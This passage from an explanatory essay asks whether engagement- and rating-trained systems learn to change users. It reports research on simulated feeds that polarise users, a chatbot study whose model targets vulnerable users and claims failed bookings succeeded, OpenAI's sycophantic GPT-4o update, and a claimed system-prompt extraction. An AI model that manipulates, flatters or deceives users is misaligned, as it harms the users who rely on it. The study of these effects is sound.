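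The main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step the system can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Conspiracy content turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and he returns to his original outlook if the system does nothing.

| Score given by | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

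The first push scores −100 because the original Bob judges it, and every later push scores +100. Over two steps, converting him yields 0 and leaving him alone yields 20. Over three steps, converting him yields 100 and leaving him alone yields 30, and the gap widens with every further step. A system that maximises real-time reward over more than two steps therefore converts Bob and keeps him converted. The original Bob would want the system never to show him such content, even if he later became a believer, while the converted Bob would always want to see it. The converted Bob's preference outweighs the original's in the total only because he is present for more of the steps.

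One can object that the conclusion depends on the −100. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should give the first push a score low enough to outweigh everything that follows. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could raise his scores in response, and so on without end. There is also no agreed way to compare how strongly one person feels at two different times. In a feed that counts only clicks, the original Bob has even less influence, because however much he dislikes a video, the lowest score he can give it is 0, by not clicking. X's formula subtracts points for predicted blocks and reports, but neither measures how Bob would feel about becoming a different person.

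Another of the paper's examples is mathematically identical to Bob's, but few people would mind it. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She resents the nudge at first but welcomes it once she has more energy. An incentive to change someone therefore does not by itself show that the change would be bad. The two cases differ in facts about Bob and Diana that the model leaves out.

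Real-time reward can also favour influence that a person never wants. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After the influence has taken hold, the same person scores being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. The person would rather be left alone both before and after, yet the system does best by influencing them at every step except the last, because 20 per step is more than 5. Similarly, if worried readers clicked more on everything, a feed could gain by keeping Dana worried, even if she wanted it to stop both when she was worried and when she was calm.

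### How long the horizon must be

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about long horizons for a restricted class of cases. The person has two possible cognitive states. The model is finite and nothing in it happens by chance. Only a particular action, in a situation that the system can reach, moves the person from the first cognitive state to the second, and the person can never move back. Now compare two long-run averages:

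(average reward per step after the change) − (best average reward per step without it) > ε

If some policy satisfies this for a positive margin ε, then at every sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward will change the person. Making the change brings a one-time loss of reward, C, and then an advantage of ε per step, so it produces a net gain after roughly C/ε steps.

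The theorem does not specify how long "sufficiently long" is. Suppose changing Dana's opinions loses the app one click and afterwards brings in an extra 0.001 clicks per article. The app would need to show her about 1,000 more articles to make up for the lost click. The theorem also adds up rewards without discounting them. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, all the extra clicks together are worth less than a tenth of a click today, so changing her opinions would lower the app's total discounted reward however long she kept using it.

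How long the effect lasts matters just as much. Bob reverts when the system leaves him alone, so the theorem doesn't cover him, although the sums above give the same answer. In other cases, the incentive disappears because the effect fades. Suppose Dana's annoyance at a right-wing article lasted for only the next three articles. By showing it, the app would lose 0.2 clicks and gain 3 × 0.06 = 0.18, which is a net loss at any horizon.

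A longer horizon can also discourage some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more engagement now but leaves users disillusioned with the feed and less responsive later. A one-step system chooses clickbait, while a system with a longer horizon accounts for the later loss of engagement and avoids it. Carroll and colleagues say a system has an influence incentive whenever every optimal policy makes the user develop differently than she would have if the system had done nothing, so they attribute the clickbait to such an incentive. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's second definition, the clickbait would not count as exploited tampering, since a one-step system would choose it even if it left users unchanged. People who disagree about whether short-sighted feeds have an incentive to change users may be using different definitions.

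### What must be true of a real feed

A reward for engagement gives a recommender a practical incentive to change users' opinions only if all four of these conditions hold. The feed must be able to change opinions, and some opinions must lead to more engagement than others. The system must be able to learn this connection from its training data, and its time horizon must be long enough to include the gain.

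A recommender rewarded only for engagement gains from changing a user's opinions only if the user then clicks more. Suppose Dana clicks on 30% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, and seeing right-wing articles converts her into an equally keen right-wing reader, with those rates swapped. Her opinions would have reversed, but the app would have gained nothing. An engagement reward therefore has no built-in political direction, unlike a reward that contains an opinion target. It favours whichever outlook goes with the most clicking, which may differ between users and between topics.

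The system must also be able to detect in its data that some articles tend to precede higher click rates later, though it does not need to identify Dana's opinion. An effect as large as the invented one is easy to detect. By the usual statistical standards, an analyst could find a rise from 30% to 36% by comparing two groups of about 1,000 readers each. A rise from 30% to 30.3% would take about 370,000 readers in each group, which a large platform has. A recommender's task is harder than that of an analyst who already knows what to look for, because it has to trace a later click back to one of many earlier articles, while news events and the reader's own life also change what she clicks on.

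The app must also have already shown right-wing articles to some left-leaning readers, through exploration or ordinary variety in past feeds. Otherwise, its logs will contain no evidence of the effect. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard RL method would find such a strategy in a simulated feed, where experimenting is easy.

A recommender can have a longer horizon than its design suggests. Carroll and colleagues describe one that never plans and picks the video it predicts will lead to the most watch time over the whole session, a measure YouTube was using in 2016. The company records what happens and retrains the prediction model on the new data. The new predictions for an early video include the effects of what the system showed afterwards, so the next version can favour a video because it leads to more watch time later. If the company repeats this often enough and the predictions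 are accurate enough, the recommender converges on the policy RL would have found. Its effective horizon is then the period covered by the measure it predicts, which is one session for session watch time but could be months for user retention.

Real systems fall short of this because long-term predictions are hard to get right, users and content change between rounds of training, and platforms filter and rearrange the results before anyone sees them. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had not yet studied how much such factors weaken either kind of recommender's ability to influence its users.

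## Do systems trained this way learn to influence people?

Systems trained this way do learn to influence people in simulations, but no published study has shown a deployed recommender learning to change users' opinions to increase their later engagement. The evidence comes from experiments with simulated users, some represented by only a few numbers and others by language models, and from a chatbot update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

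An incentive can exist without any system acting on it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would raise a learner's score, "revealed" if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the learner behaves that way. Causal diagrams and calculations about Dana's clicks can show at most that an incentive is present. To find out whether it is revealed, researchers have to train a system and observe its behaviour.

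The "auto-induced distributional shift" in the title is a change in a learning system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. A feed causes such a shift when it changes its readers, because they then click on different things. The shift can also be desirable, as when an effective collision alarm makes the crashes it predicts rarer.

### Two tests for a short-sighted learner

Krueger and colleagues built two very small problems, which they call unit tests after the checks programmers run on single pieces of code. In both, a learner can accept a lower score now to make its next task easier. The designers want the learner to ignore this option, and it fails the test if it takes it.

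The first test is a prediction problem. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected error at that step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 therefore raises the expected error by about 0.25 at the current step and lowers it by σ², the variance of the first number, at the next.

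The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray.

| Reward | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting gives the learner ½ more now, whatever it did last time, but cooperating adds 1 to its next reward. A learner that always defects earns −½ per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0, so the learner should maximise only its immediate reward and defect. Defection is the desired behaviour in this test because it means the learner isn't taking its effect on the future into account.

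Ordinary training passed both tests, since it gives no credit for a benefit that arrives one step later.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that engineers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It runs many learners in parallel and, after each interval, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly alters the settings. With this addition, learners often failed both tests, especially in large populations with short intervals.

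The outer loop scores each learner on its reward at the last step of an interval. As the table shows, a learner that has defected throughout gets −½ at that step, and one that has cooperated throughout gets 0, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. Each learner still has γ = 0, and the reward is the same as before. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual cooperator, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

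Failures also appeared when the interval was a single step, so optimizing over a longer period can't explain them. Krueger and colleagues suspected that the cause was a correlation: a learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards. They checked this with Q-learning, an RL method that estimates a value for each action, using γ = 0 and no outer loop. With specially arranged starting conditions, including a made-up memory of a bad result from defecting, the learner cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without those conditions, it always came to defect.

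A company that chooses its ranking weights by how many users return a month later is running much the same outer loop by hand.

### A news site with ten kinds of reader

To see what this might do in a feed, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the simulation draws a user, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. The recommender is a small neural network trained to predict that click.

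The user's interest in the type of article at the top then goes up a little, whatever type it was. This imitates the illusory truth effect, in which people find a claim more believable if they have seen it before. Users of the same type also become more likely to return, by an amount that depends on how much that type likes the article. Readers who get what they like therefore come back more often and make up a growing share of the audience.

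The comparison used 20 trials, with the same random seeds for recommenders with and without the outer loop. The outer loop ran 20 learners and copied the most accurate ones every ten steps. It made the recommenders accurate sooner, and it also made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further from where they began. The mix of users changed faster too, and typically a single type had taken over the audience after a few hundred steps.

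The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Below that level, recommenders with the outer loop caused less change than the ordinary ones. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the incentive. If that holds outside the simulation, finding that a weak recommender doesn't influence its users is little evidence that a better one won't.

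The score here is accuracy, so it rises directly when a user becomes easier to predict, which is not always true of a score based on clicks. The simulation also separates changes in users' views from changes in who uses the site, which are easy to confuse in practice. If moderates stop visiting a site, a survey of its remaining readers will find more extreme views than before, even if nobody has changed their mind.

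### Five users and thirty articles

Krueger and colleagues got long-sighted behaviour from learners meant to be short-sighted, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a simulated recommender that was meant to look ahead. It shows a user thirty political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.999, a click on the thirtieth article is worth 97% as much as a click on the first.

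Five users make up the training population. Each consists of three numbers, the probabilities of clicking on an article from each source.

| User at the start | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

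Left-wing and right-wing users react to articles from the opposing side as Dana did in the thirty-article example. The cap is again 0.75, but the multiplier is random and averages more than 1. The recommender has no access to the users' click probabilities. Its state consists of six counts: how many articles it has shown from each of the three sources, and how many of those the user has clicked on.

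Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning and then ran the finished policy 10,000 times on each user. For the two left-wing users, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles in roughly the first quarter of the thirty, which let it identify the type of user from their responses. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing articles, which the users now clicked on far more often. The pattern for right-wing users was the same, with left and right swapped.

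The recommender showed the centrist mostly centrist articles. The polarising rule doesn't apply to this user, so right-wing or left-wing articles would have lost clicks and changed nothing. The centrist is a useful control because a recommender that had simply learned to show unpopular articles in the second quarter would have shown them to this user too.

The three phases also appeared with four users who were not in the training set, including an extreme left-winger who started at 0.50 for left-wing articles and 0.05 for the rest. The policy had therefore not just memorised its five training users. The transfer is modest, though, because the new users follow the same rule as the old ones and differ only in their starting numbers.

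Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the learned policy with a crude baseline that picks sources at random for the first ten articles, then always shows whichever source has done best. The baseline earned a similar reward without exploiting users. They find this worrying because training still produced a policy that exploits users each time they repeated it.

The baseline also polarises people, by accident, so its good score is little evidence that tampering gains few extra clicks. Ten random articles will include about three from the opposing side. If each of those multiplied the click probability by 1.2, as in the example with Dana, three would raise the strong-left user's probability from 0.40 to 0.69. A feed that left this user's opinions as they were, by showing only left-wing articles, would get 12 clicks on average. Four right-wing articles followed by 26 left-wing ones would bring almost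 20.

### What the programmers put in

In both simulations, users change because the programmers wrote a rule that changes them. Krueger and colleagues say the shift happens "by construction" and call their news site an extremely crude representation of reality. They are comparing two training methods in the same simulated world. Since the ordinary recommenders faced the same users, the rule alone can't explain the extra drift. However, the result depends on the settings. It holds when the audience starts out evenly mixed and when the mix of users changes faster than their interests do.

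The objection applies more strongly to Kasirzadeh and Evans. They chose plain Q-learning over the deep version that industry prefers because the plain version provably converges on the best policy. That was sensible, since they could not have told whether a harmless policy from the deep version reflected a lack of incentive or poor training. But in a simulation that rewards polarising people, an algorithm guaranteed to find the most rewarded policy is almost certain to learn to polarise them. The experiment still shows that the algorithm could find this strategy from clicks alone, in a practical amount of training, without access to the hidden probabilities.

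They cite the research behind their polarising rule and reply that they meant only to test whether a system would exploit such an effect if it existed. They concede that the simulation is less useful for understanding what would happen in a real feed. They ask for trials with more sources, longer sequences, deep Q-learning and users who also change for reasons of their own.

The strong-left user ends up clicking on 75% of left-wing articles instead of 40%. The simulation has no other record of the user's politics, so it shows a recommender learning to shift a preference for certain articles.

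In a simulation that Carroll, Dragan, Russell and a colleague published in 2022, an RL system also moved simulated preferences further than a myopic system did. Together, these studies make it hard to argue that learning algorithms would, as a matter of principle, miss an opportunity to influence people. But they can't show how large that opportunity is in a real feed or how much noise obscures it.

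### Chatbots that learn from a thumbs-up

Language models give researchers a richer way to simulate users, but they are also a second kind of system that might learn to influence people. Many chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a developer uses such ratings as the reward.

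Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and used other language models to simulate users. In each round, the chatbot talked with many simulated users, who rated the conversations. Training then made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the next round started with the updated chatbot. They point out that recommenders commonly learn the same way, either from repeated deployment or from simulated users.

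The experiment had four settings. In one, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, the booking tool failed, and users rated the chatbot lower for admitting this. In a third, users asked whether to try something risky, and those who went ahead had a good time and gave better ratings. In the last, users asked political questions that revealed their views.

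Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The chatbot encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had gone through, left out the risks of a dangerous choice, and agreed with political views, however extreme. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, behaved the same way.

At first every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population, in which some users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the rest were independent-minded and gave harmful advice low ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It still did this when the two groups' descriptions didn't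 mention gullibility but differed in some other way.

This kind of targeting is hard to detect from average scores. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored the same as it had before training. Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. When a second model filtered the training data to remove conversations it judged harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings but began talking users out of travelling.

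As in the feed simulations, the researchers supplied the incentive, here by instructing simulated users to reward particular kinds of bad answer. Williams and colleagues reply that the result needs only a small minority of real people to give ratings like these, which seems a fair assumption. The model found the strategy on its own, even though its earlier training had pushed against it, and also learned which cues indicated when to use it.

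It is less clear that the chatbot learned to change anyone. In the political setting, the conversation lasts one exchange and the chatbot agrees with what the user already believes. In the therapy setting, the user already has the harmful wish when the conversation starts. The third setting is closest to the trade in Dana's feed because the chatbot steers the user into a choice that improves its later ratings, but its conversations last only two turns and Williams and colleagues describe the set-up as unrealistic. They also tried horizons of up to ten turns, but training became so unstable that they saw no significant increase in harm compared with horizons of one or two turns. Influence over weeks or months remains untested.

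### How a chatbot differs from a feed

A feed can only pick from what other people have posted, so it can't change a user's mind with an argument that nobody has written. A chatbot has far more possible actions because it writes a new answer for each person, and it can fit an argument to a worry that the user mentioned a minute earlier.

A feed has to infer Dana's politics from clicks, which is hard for the reasons Alice and Bob illustrate, but Dana may tell a chatbot directly. People also ask chatbots for advice on private matters and may act on a single answer. They don't ask a feed for advice, but it may choose dozens of items a day for the same person over many years, so small effects have time to add up.

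Ratings and clicks also reward different things. A user may click on an article that infuriates them, which an engagement ranker counts as a success, but they would probably give an infuriating answer a thumbs-down. Training on ratings therefore pulls a chatbot towards agreeing with users, while a feed can gain clicks by showing people content from their opponents, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender did.

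A chatbot can also change users' beliefs simply by agreeing with them, without any planning. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who update their beliefs by the rules of probability but don't suspect that the chatbot is inclined to agree with them. When such a user leans slightly towards a false belief, the chatbot supports it, and the user treats the reply as new evidence. The simulation ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of agreeableness. Some users became confident of something false. This also happened with a chatbot that made things up without favouring the user's view, but significantly less often.

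Because of these differences, results about chatbots carry over to feeds only in part. They do support the general point that training on people's reactions can teach a system to exploit people's weaknesses. They don't show that a system limited to ordering existing posts could do as much. (Researchers have also trained language models to persuade, which is a different matter, since there the change of opinion is the goal.)

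### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months after the experiments by Williams and colleagues, something similar happened in a real product. OpenAI began to roll out a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users found it absurdly flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, and the next day it started to restore the old version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

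OpenAI trains its models with RL on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. The company believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. In some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse.

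The checks before release mostly looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery in its release process and released the model because of the user data. Flattery is hard to detect from data on what users like, because it can make them like the model more.

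This is the best real-world evidence that ratings from ordinary users can push a deployed system towards pleasing them against their own interests. It is limited as evidence about causes, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and the update changed several things at once. The model's hidden instructions may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained the instructions from before and after the rollback, and pointed to differences that could have produced the flattery.

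The episode also differs from the long-horizon worry about feeds. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. By this account, the model went wrong because its training relied too much on immediate reactions. OpenAI published no evidence that the model had learned to change users so that they would give better ratings later, and it reported no measurements of whether anyone's beliefs had changed during those few days.

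### Audiences played by language models

Other researchers have used simulated audiences to study the people and programs that write posts for feeds. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write social media posts about news articles. Twenty simulated readers with different personalities compared pairs of posts, and training favoured the posts most of them preferred.

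The headline result, a 7.5% gain in engagement together with a 188.6% rise in disinformation, comes from one of the two models, Qwen. After training, Qwen's posts won about 57.5% of contests against those of the untrained version, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The other model, Llama, also improved, winning about 52.4%, but the share of its posts containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. This fall contradicts El and Zou's statement that harmful behaviour rose across all their tasks for both models. Models evidently don't need to make things up to please an audience, although they may learn to do so.

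The researchers tested one task on real people. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. That is decent evidence that gains with simulated customers can carry over to real ones, but the test covered only sales descriptions, not posts about the news. The simulated readers also don't change from one contest to the next, so the training rewards the model for exploiting their tastes and can't reward it for altering them.

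Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, simulated shoppers whose tastes can change, 5,000 for office products and 20,000 for toys, with profiles based on real Amazon histories. In each of 15 cycles, every shopper picked one item from a list, and the recommender then retrained on all the choices. Periodically, a language model rewrote each shopper's profile to reflect their choices. Newer recommenders that generate a code for the next item generally narrowed the range of products less than older ones that score items individually. The shoppers had to pick something in every cycle, even if they wanted none of the items, which may itself push their tastes towards whatever the recommender offers. The study measures which products people see, which is different from measuring changes in their opinions.

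Simulations that do track opinions tend to simplify something else. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), a language model reads a post and returns the user's new stance. It receives the user's current stance, stubbornness and relationship to the sender, but no memory of earlier posts. A user who has read nine hostile articles therefore responds to the tenth exactly as someone with the same stance who has read none. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) improves on click counts by asking its simulated users for their private views, separately from what they post. However, its feed follows a fixed formula that favours authors with similar opinions, and the paper warns that this choice could create echo chambers by itself. A fixed formula also can't discover a strategy, so the study can show how a feed affects simulated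 opinions but not whether a recommender would learn to exploit them.

Language models have begun to simulate users in the training of actual recommenders. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of recommenders built around language models, describes simulated users that produce training data for RL. In *More Than a Score* (2026), a simulator comments on each suggestion based on the user's past preferences, and the comments guide the recommender's revisions. If those preferences stay fixed during training, the recommender can't be rewarded for changing them. If they can change, the recommender could learn ways of changing them that work on the language model but might not work on people.

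There is already evidence that real and simulated users respond differently. *PRISM-X* (2026) compares chatbots' conversations with each. The chatbot flatters real users more than they flatter it, but simulated users flatter the chatbot more than it flatters them, from the first reply onwards. Real users and chatbots also tend to escalate each other's flattery, whereas a chatbot becomes less flattering as a simulated user becomes more so. A simulation could therefore get a feedback loop wrong even if each simulated reply looked natural. In this case, it would make mutual escalation look less likely than it is.

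### Testing a live feed

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) describes the trade-off between live experiments and simulations. Experiments on live platforms observe real behaviour, but platform policies restrict them and they seldom last long. Simulations can run for any length of time and compare scenarios that never occurred, but they rely on assumptions that may be false. Ethical concerns further limit live experiments, since a direct test would mean trying to manipulate people without their knowledge.

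To show convincingly that a recommender has learned to influence people, researchers would have to randomly assign users to a feed with a long horizon or a short one and survey their opinions. They would need to find that opinions moved further under the long horizon and that the people who had changed then clicked more. Even then, the change could be a side effect. To rule that out, they would have to examine the feed's choices, for example whether the long-horizon feed kept showing certain readers articles unlikely to get immediate clicks because of what those readers did weeks later. Exploration can produce the same pattern for a while, and so can a feed that introduces someone to a subject they come to enjoy.

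Only the platforms have the data and the control over ranking to run such a test in full. The live results that YouTube and Kuaishou employees have published concern outcomes such as watch time, satisfaction and profit. A company needs to measure these outcomes to decide whether to keep a recommender, and it can do so without asking viewers about politics.

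## Can a feed shift opinions without planning ahead?

A feed that doesn't plan ahead can still change what its users like if seeing something makes people want more of it. The feed shows whatever is most likely to get a click now, and its operator retrains it on the resulting clicks, so each round starts from behaviour that the previous round helped produce. Most research on this feedback loop models preferences rather than opinions. Some of it looks at an even weaker effect, in which the system's record of a person changes while the person stays the same.

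### Eight weeks of politics

Suppose Dana clicks on 30% of the articles she sees about politics and the same share of those about science. In the first week the app shows her 20 of each. By luck she clicks on seven about politics and five about science, so the app estimates her click rates at 35% and 25%. From then on it shows her 100 articles a week, all on the topic with the higher estimate, and recalculates that estimate from all her clicks so far.

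What happens next depends on how the articles affect her. The table gives the app's estimate for politics in three invented cases. In the first, the articles don't change her real click rate. In the second, each week of nothing but politics raises it by two percentage points, and in the third, each such week lowers it by two.

| After week | No effect | Interest grows | Boredom |
|---|---|---|---|
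| 1 | 35.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 2 | 30.8% | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| 4 | 30.3% | 32.2% | 28.4% |
| 6 | 30.2% | 34.0% | 26.3% |
| 8 | 30.1% | 36.0% | 24.3% |

The estimate for science stays at 25% throughout, because the app shows no science and so collects no data on it. In the first case Dana hasn't changed, but one lucky click and one unlucky one have removed science from her feed. In the second, her real click rate for politics has reached 42% by week eight, so what the app wrongly assumed about her at the start has become true. Boredom pushes the estimate for politics below 25% after week eight, and the app switches to science.

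Showing Dana science again would help most early on. In week three, the app would soon find that she likes the two topics about equally. By week eight in the second case, it would confirm that she prefers politics.

### The same tastes, a narrower record

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, studied a version of the first case. They simulated 100 users with fixed preferences and added ten new items in every round. Each user picked one item per round, based on how much they expected to enjoy it multiplied by a weight for its place in the list. The weight for place n was n^−0.8, so a user picked the second item over the first only if they expected to enjoy it 1.7 times as much, and the tenth over the first only if they expected to enjoy it 6.3 times as much.

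Some of the simulated recommenders learned from users' choices once, after 50 rounds, while others retrained every round after the first ten. Repeated retraining made users' choices more alike, but users did not benefit more from the items they chose. Those who benefited least from the recommendations had also become most like other users. Some similarity is harmless, since people with similar tastes should choose similar things. But according to the summary in *T-RECS* (2021), which describes a toolkit for such simulations, choices became more alike than they would have been if everyone had received the items that suited them best.

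The cause is the "algorithmic confounding" in the title. A click on the top item reflects both the user's taste and the item's position, so a system that treats clicks as a measure of taste alone learns partly from its own earlier rankings.

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues ran a similar loop on about a million real ratings that 6,040 people had given to 3,706 films. In each of 20 rounds, a recommendation method drew up lists, simulated users picked films from them, and the picks were added to the data for the next round. All three methods tested recommended increasingly popular films, and the range of films they recommended shrank.

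Simple averaging explains the rise. Suppose a data set holds 1,000 ratings of films whose average popularity score is 200, and the system recommends films that average 300. If users add 100 ratings of those, the average in the data rises to 209. It keeps rising as long as the recommended films have a higher average than the data. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System (2020)*, a survey, cites several simulations in which the same thing happens and unpopular items also lose the small audience they had.

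The feedback loop affected women, the smaller group, more than men. Women made up 28% of the users and had given about a quarter of the ratings. Their recorded tastes moved further from their starting point than men's did, and closer to the population average, which mostly reflected men's tastes.

Mansoury and colleagues stress that these are changes in how the system represents people's tastes, not in the tastes themselves. The chance that a simulated user picks a film depends only on the film's rank in the list, not on the user's taste, so the drift in the records is largely built into the simulation. A real viewer could ignore the list and search for something else.

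### When interest runs away and when it settles

The other two columns of Dana's table allow the person to change. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, worked out when such a loop gets out of hand. In the simplest version of their model, each showing of an item changes the user's interest in it by this rule:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

Here μₜ is the user's interest after t showings, positive for liking and negative for dislike. k sets how strongly current interest affects the change at each showing, and b is a constant added each time. With k = 0.1 and b = 0, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten showings and 117 after fifty, while an interest of −1 falls just as fast. With k = −0.1 and b = 0.2, interest settles at 2 wherever it starts. In general, interest settles when k is between −2 and 0, and grows without limit in either the positive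 or negative direction when k is positive.

In this model, the person's psychology determines whether an interest becomes extreme, and the recommender controls only how fast this happens, by showing each item more or less often. Even a feed that chose items at random would eventually push a self-reinforcing interest to an extreme.

Jiang and colleagues compared how quickly different ways of choosing items shift a user's interests. Their simulated user sees five out of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Clicking an item changes interest in it by a small amount, and passing it over changes interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. Random choice shifted interests most slowly. Two bandit methods, which mix popular choices with experiments, were faster, and a ranker with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests was faster still. A more accurate one-step ranker can therefore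 cause more drift. Adding a little random noise to the perfect ranker sped up the drift further, because the noise exposed the user to items whose appeal grew faster. Adding more noise slowed the drift again.

A steady supply of new items stopped the drift under random choice and both bandit methods, but not under the perfect ranker. Publishing new articles all day doesn't necessarily protect a news site from drift, because Jiang and colleagues let an "item" stand for a whole category, and a site's categories hardly change from year to year.

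The simulation also assumes that a click and a pass affect interest equally strongly. When clicks increase interest, it grows on average only if the user clicks more than half the time. Dana clicks on 30% of political articles, so under this rule her interest in politics would slowly fall. The general theorems allow a different threshold, but someone would have to measure it in real readers.

### Turning towards what one sees

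Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a rule taken from research on how opinions polarise. They represent a user's preferences as an arrow p of length one and each item as another arrow, q. The smaller the angle between them, the more the user likes the item. After each item the user's arrow becomes

p + η(p · q)q

rescaled to length one. The product p · q is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The number η sets how impressionable the user is. Someone who likes an item turns towards it, and someone who dislikes it turns away.

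Suppose Dana likes an article only moderately, with p · q = 0.5, and η is 0.1. If the feed keeps showing her articles of that kind, her liking rises to 0.83 after ten and 0.97 after twenty. In this model, anything she likes slightly will become a favourite with enough repetition, so a recommender needs almost no skill. A high rating is therefore poor evidence that the feed has found what she originally wanted.

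When every user keeps seeing the nearest available item, people who started with slightly different tastes end up with identical ones. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse" and distinguish it from polarisation, in which a population splits into two camps. Polarisation doesn't require a personalised feed. In an earlier model that they build on, everyone sees the same randomly chosen content and still ends up at one of two poles.

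In this model, a feed can also hold a user's preferences nearly still, but it has to mix items at random in the right proportions, because repeating the item closest to her tastes would pull her towards it. Suppose Dana's interests lie exactly between sport and politics. A feed could choose at random between sport stories with some politics in them and political stories with some sport. The pulls would balance, and any drift would tend to correct itself. If the feed had only pure sport and pure politics, which are at right angles in the model, nothing would pull her back to the middle, so the method needs a varied stock of items. It also requires knowing Dana's initial preferences, although every article shown to learn them may change them. The proof assumes that she becomes less impressionable over time.

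The model leaves out boredom, which Dean and Morgenstern mention as an opposing force, citing evidence that people quickly tire of very similar recommendations. People might well stay interested in a subject after getting bored with any one article about it, so a feed could give them variety while staying on the same subject.

### One sleep reminder in 400 videos

A large field experiment suggests that real feeds also have gaps in their data, as the app did on Dana and science. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos, mostly under thirty seconds, telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep.

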